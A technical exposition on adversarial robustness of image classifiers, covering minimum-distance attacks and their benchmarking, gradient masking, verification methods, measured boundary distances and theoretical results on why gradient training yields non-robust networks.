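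An attack at a fixed radius shows only whether each image fails within that radius. An image whose boundary is half a brightness step away and one whose boundary is 7.9 steps away both fail at 8/255. A network with 0% robust accuracy at 8/255 might have typical distances of 0.1 steps or 7 steps. Measuring the distance for every image gives the robust accuracy at every radius, with no further attacks. In Croce and Hein's timings on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 100 restarts of PGD at five radii took 31,900 seconds, and 100 restarts of FAB took 12,093 seconds for all radii.

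Repeating a fixed-radius attack at smaller and smaller radii also gives a distance, and this turns out to be one of the best ways to find one. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks and, for a smaller selection of implementations, four ImageNet networks. Every attack had the same allowance of 2,000 passes through the network per image. For each image they took the shortest change that any attack found as the best available estimate, and they scored each attack by

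$$\xi = \frac{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - A^*}$$

Here $\rho$ is the clean accuracy and $\epsilon_0$ is the radius at which the pooled best results bring robust accuracy to zero. $A$ is the area under the attack's curve of robust accuracy against radius, up to $\epsilon_0$, and $A^*$ is the same area for the pooled best. The area equals the average distance the attack found, counting misclassified images as zero and distances above $\epsilon_0$ as $\epsilon_0$. An attack scores 100% if it always matches the pooled best.

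In $L_\infty$ on CIFAR-10, the self-adjusting versions of PGD, both with a search over radii, scored highest, at 97.6% and 97.5%. In $L_2$, DDN and one of the PGD versions tied at 92.9%, and FMN scored 90.8%. FAB wasn't among the top five in either norm. Foolbox's implementation of DeepFool was among the five worst, at 40.6% in $L_2$ and 46.8% in $L_\infty$. It stops at the first misclassified point, so it used only about a quarter of its allowance in $L_2$ and an eighth in $L_\infty$. DeepFool distances are therefore better for comparing networks than as absolute values, and even the comparison fails if the networks' boundaries differ in shape.

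No attack reached 100%, which supports pooling several of them. The pooled best is still only an upper bound on the true distance, so a score of 97.6% measures the gap to other attacks, not to the true distance. Scores also varied widely between implementations of the same attack. In $L_1$ on CIFAR-10, the original version of self-adjusting PGD scored 90.9%, while the version in the ART library scored about 26%. Cinà and colleagues attributed the gap to the ART version's default of five random starts instead of one, which used up the allowance before the attack could try smaller radii.

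### Saturated scores and gradient masking

All of these attacks, except AutoAttack's random search, depend on gradients, and a network's gradients can mislead them without the network being any more robust. Suppose we apply the hyperbolic tangent, $\tanh$, which maps every number into the range from −1 to 1, to the circle score. The sign of the score doesn't change, so the boundary is the same circle. At (2, 0) the new score is 0.995 and its gradient has length 0.0395, because $\tanh$ is nearly flat at 3, the plain score there. The first estimate of the distance is 0.995/0.0395, or 25.2, compared with 0.75 for the plain score.

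DeepFool then moves to about (−23.2, 0), on the far side of the disc. The original class still wins there, and the gradient is so small that a computer rounds it to zero. The attack can't continue, so it returns no distance. An evaluation that counts an image as robust when the attack fails would record the starting point as safe, although it is one unit from the boundary.

For a score $s$, the $\tanh$ multiplies the first estimate by $\sinh(2s)/(2s)$. This factor is 1.007 at $s=0.1$, 1.8 at $s=1$ and 33.6 at $s=3$, so the saturation has little effect near the boundary and the largest effect on inputs with large scores. Attacks that it weakens can therefore make inputs with a large logit margin look further from the boundary than they are, which can bias studies that compare margin with distance.

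Researchers call this gradient masking: adversarial examples exist nearby, but the gradient does little to help an attack find them. In ordinary classifiers, softmax and the usual cross-entropy training loss cause it, because the loss gradient shrinks towards zero as confidence approaches 100%. Croce and Hein showed how badly this can distort an evaluation by attacking a ResNet-110 that Pang and colleagues had trained on CIFAR-10 with a new loss, using perturbations of up to 8/255. PGD on the cross-entropy loss left 90.2% robust accuracy. When they divided the logits by a million, which does not move the decision boundary, the same attack left 12.9%, and with a larger step size 2.5%. FAB left 0.3% without any rescaling.

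Multiplying the logits by a constant doesn't change FAB's output, because the constant cancels between the gap and its gradient. Croce and Hein also attribute FAB's resistance to masking to its using only the gradient's direction, but the circle example shows that this explanation doesn't always hold. The $\tanh$ leaves the gradient's direction unchanged but shrinks its length far more than it shrinks the score, so the linearized boundary moves and FAB's first step, like DeepFool's, is 25.2 long. FMN is safer here because it uses the distance estimate only as a limit and takes a step of preset length. With a step length of 1, it goes straight from (2, 0) to the circle. From (5, 0) it would fail too, because the score there is $\tanh(24)$ and standard floating-point arithmetic rounds the gradient to zero.

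One remedy is to change the loss that the attack uses. Carlini and Wagner's objective and FMN both use the logit margin, which doesn't flatten with confidence the way cross-entropy does. For AutoAttack, Croce and Hein designed the difference of logits ratio:

$$\text{DLR}(x) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{j\neq y} z_j}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

The ratio's numerator is the logit margin, and its denominator is the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. Adding a constant to all the logits or multiplying them all by a positive constant leaves the ratio unchanged, so a network can't weaken the attack just by having large logits. *AttackBench* compared two implementations of self-adjusting PGD on ImageNet. One library's version, which used the ratio, scored 95.9% in $L_2$ and 97% in $L_\infty$, while the original code, which used cross-entropy, scored 36.2% and 39.1%. The comparison didn't vary the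 loss alone, so other differences between the two programs may have contributed.

Logit pairing is the best-known defence with this problem. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed it in 2018 as an extra training penalty. Adversarial logit pairing penalizes differences between the logits of an image and those of its attacked version, and clean logit pairing does the same for two unrelated clean images. Both push the network towards logits that vary little, which flattens the loss surface that gradient-based attacks follow but doesn't necessarily move the decision boundary. Within months, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye reduced the accuracy of an ImageNet network trained with adversarial logit pairing to 0.6%, using an attack size that Kannan and colleagues had considered. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that PGD with better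 settings and many random starts removed most of the apparent robustness of clean logit pairing.

Logit pairing helps somewhat, but early measurements greatly overstated its benefit. Ngnawé and colleagues later trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. At a perturbation size of 8/255, robust accuracy was 40.2% with adversarial logit pairing, 40.1% with clean logit pairing and 36.9% with standard adversarial training, so pairing added about three percentage points.

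Running an attack with no limit on perturbation size catches some of these failures. The attack should always succeed, because it could replace the image with one from another class. Cinà and colleagues treat a success rate below 100% as a sign that something is wrong with the attack, and DeepFool in the ART library reached only 84.9% on CIFAR-10 in $L_2$. An attack that always succeeds can still find perturbations larger than necessary, and so overestimate the distance.

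### Exact solvers and bound propagation

A lower bound has to cover every possible change to the input, including those no attack would try. This is possible in principle for ReLU networks. For any fixed combination of units switched on and off, the network is linear, so finding the shortest change that reaches the boundary is a routine calculation. An exact solver has to consider every combination that can occur.

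The score gap of the one-unit network from earlier, $x-11\max(0,x-10)$, is zero at $x=0$ with the unit off and at $x=11$ with the unit on. These points are 8 and 3 away from $x=8$, so the exact distance to the decision boundary is the smaller number, 3.

For larger networks, the solver writes each unit's state as a variable $a$ that must be 0 or 1. If a unit's input $t$ is known to lie between $l<0$ and $u>0$, these constraints force its output $v$ to equal $\max(0,t)$:

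$$v\ge 0,\quad v\ge t,\quad v\le u\,a,\quad v\le t-l(1-a),\quad a\in\{0,1\}$$

With $a=1$ they reduce to $v=t$, and with $a=0$ to $v=0$. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of optimization problem that general-purpose software can solve. Other exact methods, such as Reluplex (2017), use logic solvers that split on the same two cases. Thirty undecided units allow about a billion combinations of cases. Solvers rule out most of them early, especially when the changes are small enough that most units can't switch state, but the worst-case number of combinations still doubles with each undecided unit.

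Ngnawé and colleagues, citing a 2019 study by Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, put the practical limit for exact methods at about 100,000 activations. The usual ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, a small network by current standards, has about 557,000. Croce and Hein also say that exact methods require too much computation to be practical for large networks trained in the ordinary way.

Bound propagation gives up exactness for speed. It starts with the range of each input under all allowed changes and works out, layer by layer, a range that certainly contains each unit's value. If the lowest possible gap at the output is still positive, no change of that size can alter the decision. The simplest version treats every quantity as an independent interval. From $x=8$ with radius $r$ between 2 and 8, $x$ is at least $8-r$ and the unit's output is at most $r-2$, so the gap is at least

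$$(8-r)-11(r-2)=30-12r$$

This is positive for $r$ below 2.5, which guarantees a distance of 2.5, while the Lipschitz bound for the same input guaranteed only 2. The interval bound still falls short of 3 because it combines the lowest $x$ with the highest output of the unit, and these can't occur together.

Linear relaxation avoids much of this loss by bounding each unit's output with straight lines in its input instead of with constants. The upper bound is the line through the two ends of the ReLU curve over the unit's range. The lowest gap then occurs at one end of the interval and is the smaller of $8-r$ and $30-10r$. Both are positive for $r$ below 3, so here the guaranteed distance equals the true one. With many units in many layers, the errors from the straight lines add up and the guarantee falls below the true distance, often far below. Verifiers can reduce these errors by splitting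 undecided units into on and off cases and bounding each case separately. With enough splitting, this becomes an exact method and requires as much computation as one.

Bound propagation works on larger networks than exact solvers do, but Ngnawé and colleagues wrote in 2024 that WideResNets, a common design for robust image classifiers, and large transformers were still difficult for it, even on graphics processors. Most work on robust networks this large therefore reports only attack results. Randomized smoothing scales further, but its guarantee applies to a classifier that averages the network's answers over random noise, not to the network itself.

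### The CLEVER estimate

Weng and colleagues proposed CLEVER in 2018 to get around these size limits. It uses the fact that the logit margin divided by the local Lipschitz constant of the score gap is a lower bound on the distance to the boundary. Computing that constant exactly is also intractable, so CLEVER estimates it. It samples batches of random points from a ball around the input and records the largest gradient norm of the gap in each batch. It then fits a distribution from extreme value theory to these maxima and takes the distribution's upper limit as its estimate of the constant.

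CLEVER needs only gradients, so it runs on large networks, but its result isn't a guaranteed lower bound on the distance. A guarantee requires a Lipschitz constant at least as large as the true one, and an estimate from samples can be too small. Goodfellow raised this objection in 2018 in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*. If a network is flat nearly everywhere and changes abruptly in a few thin regions, almost every sampled gradient is near zero, so CLEVER gives a large distance even if the boundary is close.

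High dimension makes this worse. Suppose the steep region fills a billionth of the ball. A million random points would miss it 99.9% of the time, and the fitted distribution would then not reflect the gradients there. An attack doesn't sample at random but moves towards places where the score falls. The estimate also takes a lot of computation because, as Ngnawé and colleagues note, a good approximation needs many samples. CLEVER scores are best read as rough estimates. Like attacks, they are unreliable when gradients are masked, but they don't provide an actual misclassified input, as a successful attack does.

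### Distances in trained image classifiers

Pintor and colleagues published one of the fuller tables of distances, covering seven networks and 1,000 test images from each dataset. They ran several attacks on every image, with 10 to 16 settings for each attack. The table below gives the smallest median distance that any attack achieved, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Data | Training | Median $L_2$ distance | Median $L_\infty$ distance |
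|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 1.41 | 0.134 |
| MNIST | On $L_\infty$ attacks | 1.23 | 0.330 |
| MNIST | On $L_2$ attacks | 2.50 | 0.226 |
| MNIST | With interval bounds, for $L_\infty$ | 0.79 | 0.402 |
| CIFAR-10 | On $L_\infty$ attacks | 0.61 | 0.032 |
| CIFAR-10 | On $L_\infty$ attacks, with extra data | 0.69 | 0.040 |
| CIFAR-10 | On $L_2$ attacks | 0.91 | 0.024 |

On MNIST, training on $L_\infty$ attacks made the $L_\infty$ distance about two and a half times as long as the ordinary network's, but made the $L_2$ distance slightly shorter. The network trained with interval bounds had the longest $L_\infty$ distance and the shortest $L_2$ distance of the four. The distance in one norm is therefore a poor predictor of the distance in another. The CIFAR-10 distances of 0.024 to 0.040 are about 6 to 10 of the 255 brightness steps.

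The median $L_\infty$ distance in the first CIFAR-10 row, 0.032, is just above 8/255, but the best evaluations gave that network only 44% robust accuracy at 8/255. If misclassified images count as distance zero, as Pintor and colleagues describe, the median should be below 8/255, so the published median probably covers only the correctly classified images.

Ordinary networks on photographs have much shorter distances. Pintor and colleagues also attacked two ImageNet networks with ordinary training, using 1,000 images and an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.0004. This limit is a tenth of one brightness step, too small a change for an ordinary 8-bit image file to store. FMN succeeded within it on 55.2% of the images for ResNet18 and 49.0% for VGG16, though these rates may include images that the networks already misclassified. Older measurements by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues show the same ordering.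 The average change, relative to the image's length, was 11% to 20% for two networks on handwritten digits, 2.3% to 3.0% for two on CIFAR-10, and 0.19% to 0.27% for two on ImageNet.

Robust accuracies at fixed radii cover newer networks, but only at one radius each. Ngnawé and colleagues list 19 networks trained for robustness on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracies between 36.9% and 67.7% at 8/255. In the most robust network, more than two thirds of test images are classified correctly and are more than 8 brightness steps from any boundary the attacks found. On CIFAR-100, the 13 networks reached between 19.0% and 39.2% at the same radius. On ImageNet, five networks reached between 25.3% and 48.1% at 4/255, so under half of the images had a measured distance above 4 steps even for the most robust one.

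Ngnawé and colleagues measured the distances with FAB on all 10,000 test images, without limiting the size of the perturbation. The robust accuracy calculated from these distances differed from AutoAttack's by 1.3 points or less on average, which makes a widespread failure of FAB on these networks unlikely. But the check isn't fully independent, because AutoAttack includes a version of FAB. It also tests the distances at only one radius, so it would not detect, for example, that FAB had placed an image 20 steps from the boundary when the true distance was 10.

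Xu and colleagues' results suggest the same limit. They found that FAB, given enough iterations, reliably reaches boundary points that are closer to the image than any neighbouring boundary points. A closer point may exist elsewhere on the boundary.

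## What ordinary training does to the distance

The short distances to the decision boundary measured in ordinary image classifiers could already be present when the weights are random, or training could produce them. The training loss depends on the logit margins of the training images but has no term for the distance, so any change in the distance during training is a side effect. Researchers have tried both to measure this change and to derive it.

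### The distance over the course of training

Mickisch and colleagues used the DeepFool attack to estimate the average distance from the images to the decision boundary after every epoch, one full pass through the training data. Their main example is a convolutional network trained for 40 epochs on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The average distance was very small before training and peaked after one epoch. It then fell, quickly at first and more slowly later, while the training and test errors fell too. The pattern was the same in $L_2$ and $L_\infty$, with no significant difference between training and test images. In a fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, the error was soon close to zero, but the distance still shrank slightly after the first epoch. The group says the trend also holds on CIFAR-10 but left the discussion of those results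 for a later version of the paper, so the evidence on photographs is thinner.

Neither overfitting nor limited network size seems to explain why the distance shrinks during ordinary training. Overfitting would make the test error rise, but it was falling while the distance shrank. If the networks were too small to be both accurate and robust, the distance would shrink under any training method, but the same designs kept a much larger distance when half of each training batch consisted of attacked images.

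They suggest an explanation based on the misclassified images. These lie much closer to the boundary than the correctly classified ones, and most images misclassified in one epoch had also been misclassified in the epoch before. The loss penalizes these mistakes, so training moves the boundary towards these images. When the boundary passes one of them, the image becomes correctly classified but is still very close to the boundary. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the images that were already correct also tended to get closer to the boundary.

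The measurement probably understates the decline in distance. The paper describes DeepFool as operating on the softmax probabilities, which flatten as confidence rises, and this flattening makes DeepFool overshoot. Networks usually become more confident during training, so the error would inflate the distances measured later in training.

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, found the opposite trend. They trained a four-layer convolutional network on handwritten digits for 10,000 epochs, raising the learning rate as the loss fell. They then used Carlini and Wagner's attack to measure $L_2$ distances at five points in training, all after the network had reached 100% training accuracy.

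| Epoch | Training loss | Normalized margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | $10^{-10}$ | $5.65\times10^{-5}$ | 99.3% |
| 75 | $10^{-15}$ | $9.50\times10^{-5}$ | 99.3% |
| 107 | $10^{-20}$ | $1.30\times10^{-4}$ | 99.3% |
| 935 | $10^{-120}$ | $4.61\times10^{-4}$ | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | $10^{-882}$ | $1.18\times10^{-3}$ | 99.1% |

The normalized margin here is the smallest logit margin in the training set divided by the product of the layers' weight norms. For radii below about 0.3, the share of training digits farther than the radius from the decision boundary rose with each measurement. On test digits, the networks performed almost identically below a radius of 0.2, and those trained longer did better above it. Lyu and Li saw the same ordering with several attack settings.

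The distance grew much less steadily than the margins. Based on the loss values, the smallest logit margin on the training set was between 12 and 26 at epoch 38 and above 2,000 at the end. Between epochs 935 and 10,000 the normalized margin rose by a factor of 2.6, but robust accuracy did not improve at some radii. Lyu and Li suggest that the network's local Lipschitz constant also changed during training, which would weaken the relationship between normalized margin and distance.

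Mickisch and colleagues mostly followed networks that were still correcting mistakes, while Lyu and Li started measuring when no training mistakes were left and the loss was already $10^{-10}$. Both sets of results would fit a distance that falls while the network is still correcting mistakes and slowly recovers afterward. But neither group followed one network through both phases, and the studies also differ in data, network design, learning rate and attack. The decline in distance is the more relevant result for networks in practical use, because an ordinary training run ends long before the loss reaches $10^{-120}$, and at the most extreme losses Lyu and Li needed special numerical methods to train at all.

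An average distance also does not show how the distance varies with direction. Ortiz-Jimenez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, found that networks are highly invariant along directions that do not help to separate the training classes. On this account, ordinary training puts the boundary close to the images along the directions the network uses for classification and leaves it far away along most others.

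### The weight-space margin problem

Theoretical work offers an explanation of which decision boundary training tends to produce. Most of it concerns two classes and a network with a single output $f(x)$, whose sign gives the class. With labels $y=\pm1$, the product $y f(x)$ serves as the logit margin.

Lyu and Li's main theorem requires a homogeneous network, which means that multiplying all its weights by $c$ multiplies its output by $c^L$ for some fixed $L$. ReLU networks without biases are homogeneous, with $L$ equal to the number of layers, and so are two-layer ReLU networks with biases in the hidden layer. The loss must have an exponential tail, as the logistic and cross-entropy losses do, and at some point in training it must fall below a threshold that guarantees a correct answer on every training example. For ReLU networks, the theorem applies to gradient flow, which is gradient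 descent with infinitely small steps.

Under these conditions the loss goes to zero and the weights grow without limit, at a rate of $(\log t)^{1/L}$ in the training time $t$. Only the direction of the weight vector $\theta$ affects the classification, so the question is where that direction settles. Lyu and Li proved that any direction it approaches is that of a KKT point of the following problem:

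$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_n f(x_n)\ge 1 \text{ for every training example } n$$

The best solution to this weight-space margin problem points in the direction with the largest normalized margin. In 2020, Ji and Telgarsky showed that the direction of the weights converges to a single limit during training.

A KKT point, named after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker, satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum. At such a point, the weight vector is a sum of the gradients of the training margins with respect to the weights, each multiplied by a non-negative coefficient. Only examples whose margin is exactly 1 can have a positive coefficient. These conditions guarantee the best solution for a linear classifier but not for a deep network, where Lyu and Li note that gradient descent can end at a normalized margin below the maximum.

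In a linear classifier without a bias, finding the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1 also maximizes the distance from the decision boundary to the closest example, because that distance is the margin divided by the length of the weight vector. Minimizing the length of a network's weights does not necessarily maximize this distance, because a network that can produce large outputs with small weights may still be sensitive to changes in the input.

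### Clusters and the averaging classifier

Suppose the data consist of $k$ points in $d$ dimensions, each of length $\sqrt d$ and all at right angles to one another, with half in each class. Each point $\mu_q$ represents the centre of a cluster of similar inputs. Any two centres are $\sqrt{2d}$ apart, so a classifier that gets two centres of opposite classes right must put a boundary between them, and at least one of the two centres is within $\sqrt{d/2}$ of that boundary. Giving every input the class of its nearest centre achieves $\sqrt{d/2}$ for all centres at once, so this is the best possible distance.

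The averaging classifier adds up the centres of one class and subtracts those of the other:

$$f(x)=\frac1d\sum_{q=1}^{k} y_q\,\mu_q\cdot x$$

At each centre the score is $+1$ or $-1$, so every logit margin is 1. The gradient of the score has length $\sqrt{k/d}$ everywhere, so every centre is $\sqrt{d/k}$ from the boundary. The shortest change that takes a positive centre to the boundary subtracts $1/k$ of every positive centre and adds $1/k$ of every negative one. With ten clusters, weakening the input's own component lowers the score by 0.1, pushing the other four positive components below zero lowers it by 0.4, and raising the five negative components lowers it by 0.5. Together these changes bring the score from 1 to 0.

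A robust network must ignore most of these directions. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, build one with a separate ReLU unit for each training point. Each unit has weights $2\mu_q/d$ and bias $-1$, so the input to its ReLU is 1 at its own centre and $-1$ at every other centre. Adding a little of every opposing cluster to the network's input does not change the score, because those units stay off. The score reaches zero only when the input has lost half of its component along its own centre, at a distance of $\sqrt d/2$.

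The table compares the classifiers for $d=3{,}072$, the dimension of CIFAR-10 images. All three networks have a logit margin of 1 at every centre. The weight cost is half the sum of the squares of all weights and biases, $\tfrac12\|\theta\|^2$, after shifting scale between the two layers to minimise it.

| Classifier | Weight cost, $k=10$ | $L_2$ distance, $k=10$ | $L_2$ distance, $k=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
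| Averaging, with two ReLU units | 0.08 | 17.5 | 5.5 |
| One unit per cluster, no biases | 0.18 | 22.6 | 7.8 |
| One unit per cluster, biases of $-1$ | 10.0 | 27.7 | 27.7 |
| Best possible | | 39.2 | 39.2 |

Among these networks, the one with the shortest distance to the decision boundary has the smallest objective in the weight-space margin problem. The averaging network has a small objective because one unit can use the same weights for all the clusters of a class. The objective for the network with biases is more than a hundred times as large, and nearly all of it comes from the biases that make the network robust. The ranking doesn't depend on the large inputs. With centres of length 1, the objectives would be 4.5, 10 and 22.4, in the same order.

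### Every stationary point is non-robust

Vardi and colleagues proved that the preference is general for two-layer ReLU networks. Their theorem covers every KKT point of the weight-space margin problem, whatever the width of the network or its initial weights. It assumes $m$ training inputs of length $\sqrt d$, with each class making up at least a share $c$ of them, and limits their number to

$$m\le\frac{d+1}{3\,(\max_{i\neq j}|x_i\cdot x_j|+1)}$$

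Under these assumptions, some positive multiple $z$ of $\sum_i y_i x_i$ has length at most a constant times $\sqrt{d/m}/c$ and flips the classification of every training input. Subtracting $z$ from any positive input makes the score $-1$ or lower, and adding it to any negative input makes the score 1 or higher. Yet a robust network exists for the same data. If the inner product of any two inputs is at most $ad$ for some $a<1$, the construction with one unit per point classifies every input correctly, and an input must move more than $\frac{1-a}{4}\sqrt d$ to change its classification.

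The proof starts from the fact that, at a KKT point, each unit's weight vector is a weighted sum of training inputs. In units that raise the score, positive-class inputs have positive coefficients and negative-class inputs have negative ones. The signs are reversed in units that lower the score. Vardi and colleagues then show that every training example has a margin of exactly 1.

Suppose the attacker moves a positive input against $z$. Because the inputs are nearly orthogonal, the move lowers or leaves unchanged the input to every score-raising unit and raises the input to every score-lowering unit. Some score-lowering units may be switched off at the start, so Vardi and colleagues split the move in two. The first part brings all the score-lowering units to their thresholds, which cannot be far away because the weights and biases come from the same few coefficients. The second part lowers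 the score by at least 2.

Each of the $m$ examples contributes to the change in score, so the step along each one needs to be only about $1/m$ of its length, or $\sqrt d/m$. The steps are nearly orthogonal, so the whole move has length about $\sqrt{d/m}$. If $m$ grows in proportion to $d$ and the examples' inner products stay bounded, that length stays constant while the robust network's distance grows as $\sqrt d$. For random points on the sphere, the theorem allows only about $\sqrt d$ examples, apart from a logarithmic factor, and the length is then roughly $d^{1/4}$.

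The vector $z$ depends only on the training data, so the same change works on every input and on every two-layer network that gradient flow might reach. In practice, too, one change can fool a network on many images, and adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. The result also fits the correlated shortest paths described in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*.

With $d=3{,}072$, the limit on dataset size allows 1,024 exactly orthogonal inputs but only about eight random ones, far fewer than the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Vardi and colleagues give a second version that limits only the number of examples with a margin of exactly 1. This version helps if few examples have that margin after training, which nobody can check beforehand.

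Their experiments suggest that the result also holds in cases the proof doesn't cover. They trained networks 1,000 units wide on random points with random labels, in 100 to 1,000 dimensions and with up to $d^{1.5}$ examples, until the loss was below $10^{-30}$. At least 92% of the examples ended up within 10% of the smallest margin, and perturbations along one direction, with length well below $\sqrt d$, changed the predicted label of all of these. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference. Random data is an odd test of image classification, though, because the network has nothing to learn except the individual examples.

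### Good test accuracy and short distances together

A result about memorized training points might not apply to networks that generalize, so Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, replaced the points with clusters. Each input is one of $k$ nearly orthogonal centres of length $\sqrt d$ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma\le1$ in every coordinate, and all inputs in a cluster share a label. The training set needs at least $k\ln^2 d$ examples and can be much larger than $d$, which removes the tightest restriction in the earlier theorem.

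Frei and colleagues proved that, with high probability, every KKT point in this setting is a network that is accurate on new inputs but easy to fool. Its error can be made as small as one chooses if $d$ is large enough, yet a single vector proportional to $\sum_q y_q\mu_q$ changes its answer on almost all new inputs. The vector's length is at most a constant times $\sqrt{d/k}/c$, where $c$ is now the smaller class's share of the clusters. They also constructed a network with one unit per cluster that classifies new inputs correctly and changes its answer only when an input moves by more than $\sqrt d/8$.

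Accuracy on new inputs therefore doesn't separate the robust solution from the fragile one. When the clusters are tight, the trained network and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, are both almost always right. But the nearest-neighbour classifier's distance to the boundary is of order $\sqrt d$, while the network's is at most of order $\sqrt{d/k}$. Extra units don't remove this limit, because the theorem holds for any width. Other researchers had shown that a network may need many parameters to fit its data smoothly, and Frei and colleagues' result means that having enough parameters is not sufficient when gradient flow sets the weights.

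The result is asymptotic, and its conditions are demanding at realistic sizes. For orthogonal centres, Frei and colleagues require

$$k\,(4\sigma\sqrt d\,\ln d+1)\le \frac{d-4\sigma\sqrt d\,\ln d+1}{10}$$

With $d=3{,}072$ and $\sigma=1$, no number of clusters satisfies this condition. With $\sigma=1/\sqrt d$, up to nine clusters satisfy it, but each cluster is then a ball of radius about 1 and the centres are 78 apart. The theorem also contains an unspecified constant, so for nine clusters it does not by itself prove that the trained network's distance is shorter than the robust network's.

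### Feature averaging

KKT points describe the limit of infinitely long training, and a theorem about them does not determine which weights training finds. In 2024, Min and Vidal conjectured that a two-layer ReLU network trained on clustered data converges to the averaging solution. In *Feature Averaging* (2024), Li, Pan and colleagues proved a version of this conjecture for gradient descent with a finite number of steps.

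They used exactly orthogonal centres with noise of standard deviation 1, fixed the output weights and trained only the hidden layer, starting from very small random weights. After a number of steps inversely proportional to the learning rate, every unit that raises the score has weights close to

$$\lambda\sum_{j\in J_+}\frac{\mu_j}{\|\mu_j\|^2}$$

where $J_+$ is the set of positive clusters and $\lambda$ a scale that grows during training. The score-lowering units have the corresponding sum over the negative clusters. All units on one side end up nearly identical, so a network with many units behaves like the two-unit averaging network in the table. Its clean accuracy is almost perfect, and at a radius of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ its robust accuracy is almost zero.

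Unlike the weight-space theorem, this result doesn't assume that training has already succeeded. However, it needs $d$ to grow at least as fast as $k^{10}$ and the number of examples at least as fast as $k^7$. Li and colleagues say they chose these conditions to make the calculation work and that tighter ones may be possible. They also trained a network for 100 steps on 1,000 examples from ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions, far below $k^{10}$. Each unit's weights were about equally aligned with all five centres of its own class, as the theorem predicts.

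Training on finer labels changes the outcome. Li and colleagues trained a network to name the cluster of each input, then summed the softmax probabilities separately over the positive and negative clusters to get a two-class decision. They proved that each unit's weights then point towards a single centre, and that the two-class decision withstands input changes of order $\sqrt d$. In the cluster example, this happens because the softmax puts nearly all the probability on the cluster with the largest score as the weights grow, so the rule approaches the nearest-centre classifier and its distance approaches $\sqrt{d/2}$.

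Li and colleagues constructed another network that identifies each input's cluster almost perfectly but whose distance is only of order $\sqrt{d/k}$. The improvement therefore depends on which solution gradient descent finds as well as on the labels.

They tested the idea on real images by training ResNet-18 networks from scratch, some on ten classes and others on the same classes merged into two groups of five. On both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, the networks trained with ten labels had higher robust accuracy on the two-group task under an $L_2$ attack. That supports the claim that training on coarse labels reduces distance to the decision boundary. It is weaker evidence that averaging is the cause, because the ten-class networks received more information and could differ in many other ways. A separate test on CIFAR-10 examined the mechanism more directly. Li and colleagues replaced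 the final layer of a pretrained network with a small two-layer network and found averaged weights after training on two groups and separated weights after training on ten classes. However, the clusters in that test are in the network's inner features, where distance is not the same as distance in pixels.

### Directions that the data never use

According to both the averaging argument and the measurements by Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, the boundary is close in directions that separate the classes. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) described a different weakness in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*. If the training inputs all lie in a linear subspace, a trained network can have large gradients at right angles to it, and a small perturbation in those directions is then enough to change its prediction.

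For a unit in the first layer, the gradient of the loss with respect to its weights is a weighted sum of training inputs. Every update therefore stays inside the subspace that contains the training data, and the part of each weight vector outside it keeps its random initial value throughout training. This leaves the network sensitive to input changes outside the subspace, which can't be detected from the training examples because none has a component there. Melamed and colleagues show that smaller initial weights, or a penalty on the squared weights, reduce this sensitivity.

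At a KKT point the leftover part is absent, because the weights are combinations of training inputs only. But by Lyu and Li's theorem, the total weight length in a two-layer network grows only as $\sqrt{\log t}$, so the leftover part's share shrinks as $1/\sqrt{\log t}$ and can still matter after any realistic training time. Large random initial weights can therefore explain why the boundary is close in directions where the data don't vary, which the weight-space margin problem cannot explain.

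### When training reaches the best distance

Min and Vidal proved in 2024 that changing the activation function can be enough to keep gradient flow from reaching a fragile solution. Shallow networks that raise the ReLU's output to a power reach solutions with a guaranteed distance of constant order when gradient flow trains them on clustered data, according to *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026).

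The cluster example shows what the power does, assuming one unit per cluster and no biases. Measure each component of the input as a fraction of its cluster centre, so that a positive centre starts with 1 in its own component and 0 in the others. An attacker lowers the 1 to $1-s$ and raises $n$ opposing components to $b$. With plain ReLU units, the score reaches zero when $nb=1-s$, and the squared length of the change, in units of $d$, is

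$$s^2+nb^2=s^2+\frac{(1-s)^2}{n}$$

Spreading the change over more opposing clusters makes it smaller. With squared ReLU units, the condition is $nb^2=(1-s)^2$ and the squared length is $s^2+(1-s)^2$ for any $n$, so spreading the change does not help the attacker. The best choice is then $s=\tfrac12$, which gives a distance of $\sqrt{d/2}$, the largest possible. For powers above 2, spreading makes the change longer. This calculation covers only a network that already has one unit per cluster. Min and Vidal prove that training finds robust weights.

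Smorodinsky and colleagues studied a case in which an ordinary ReLU network also reaches the best distance, and asked how long it takes. There are two training points on a line, $-1$ with label $-1$ and $+1$ with label $+1$, and two hidden units:

$$f(x)=\max(0,w_1x+b_1)-\max(0,w_2x+b_2)$$

The best boundary is at 0, where both points have a distance of 1. Once both points are classified correctly with a loss below 0.5, gradient flow converges in direction to weights that put the boundary there, and gradient descent with small enough steps does too. During the descent each unit eventually responds to only one of the points, and the boundary is then at

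$$x^\star=\frac{b_2-b_1}{w_1-w_2}$$

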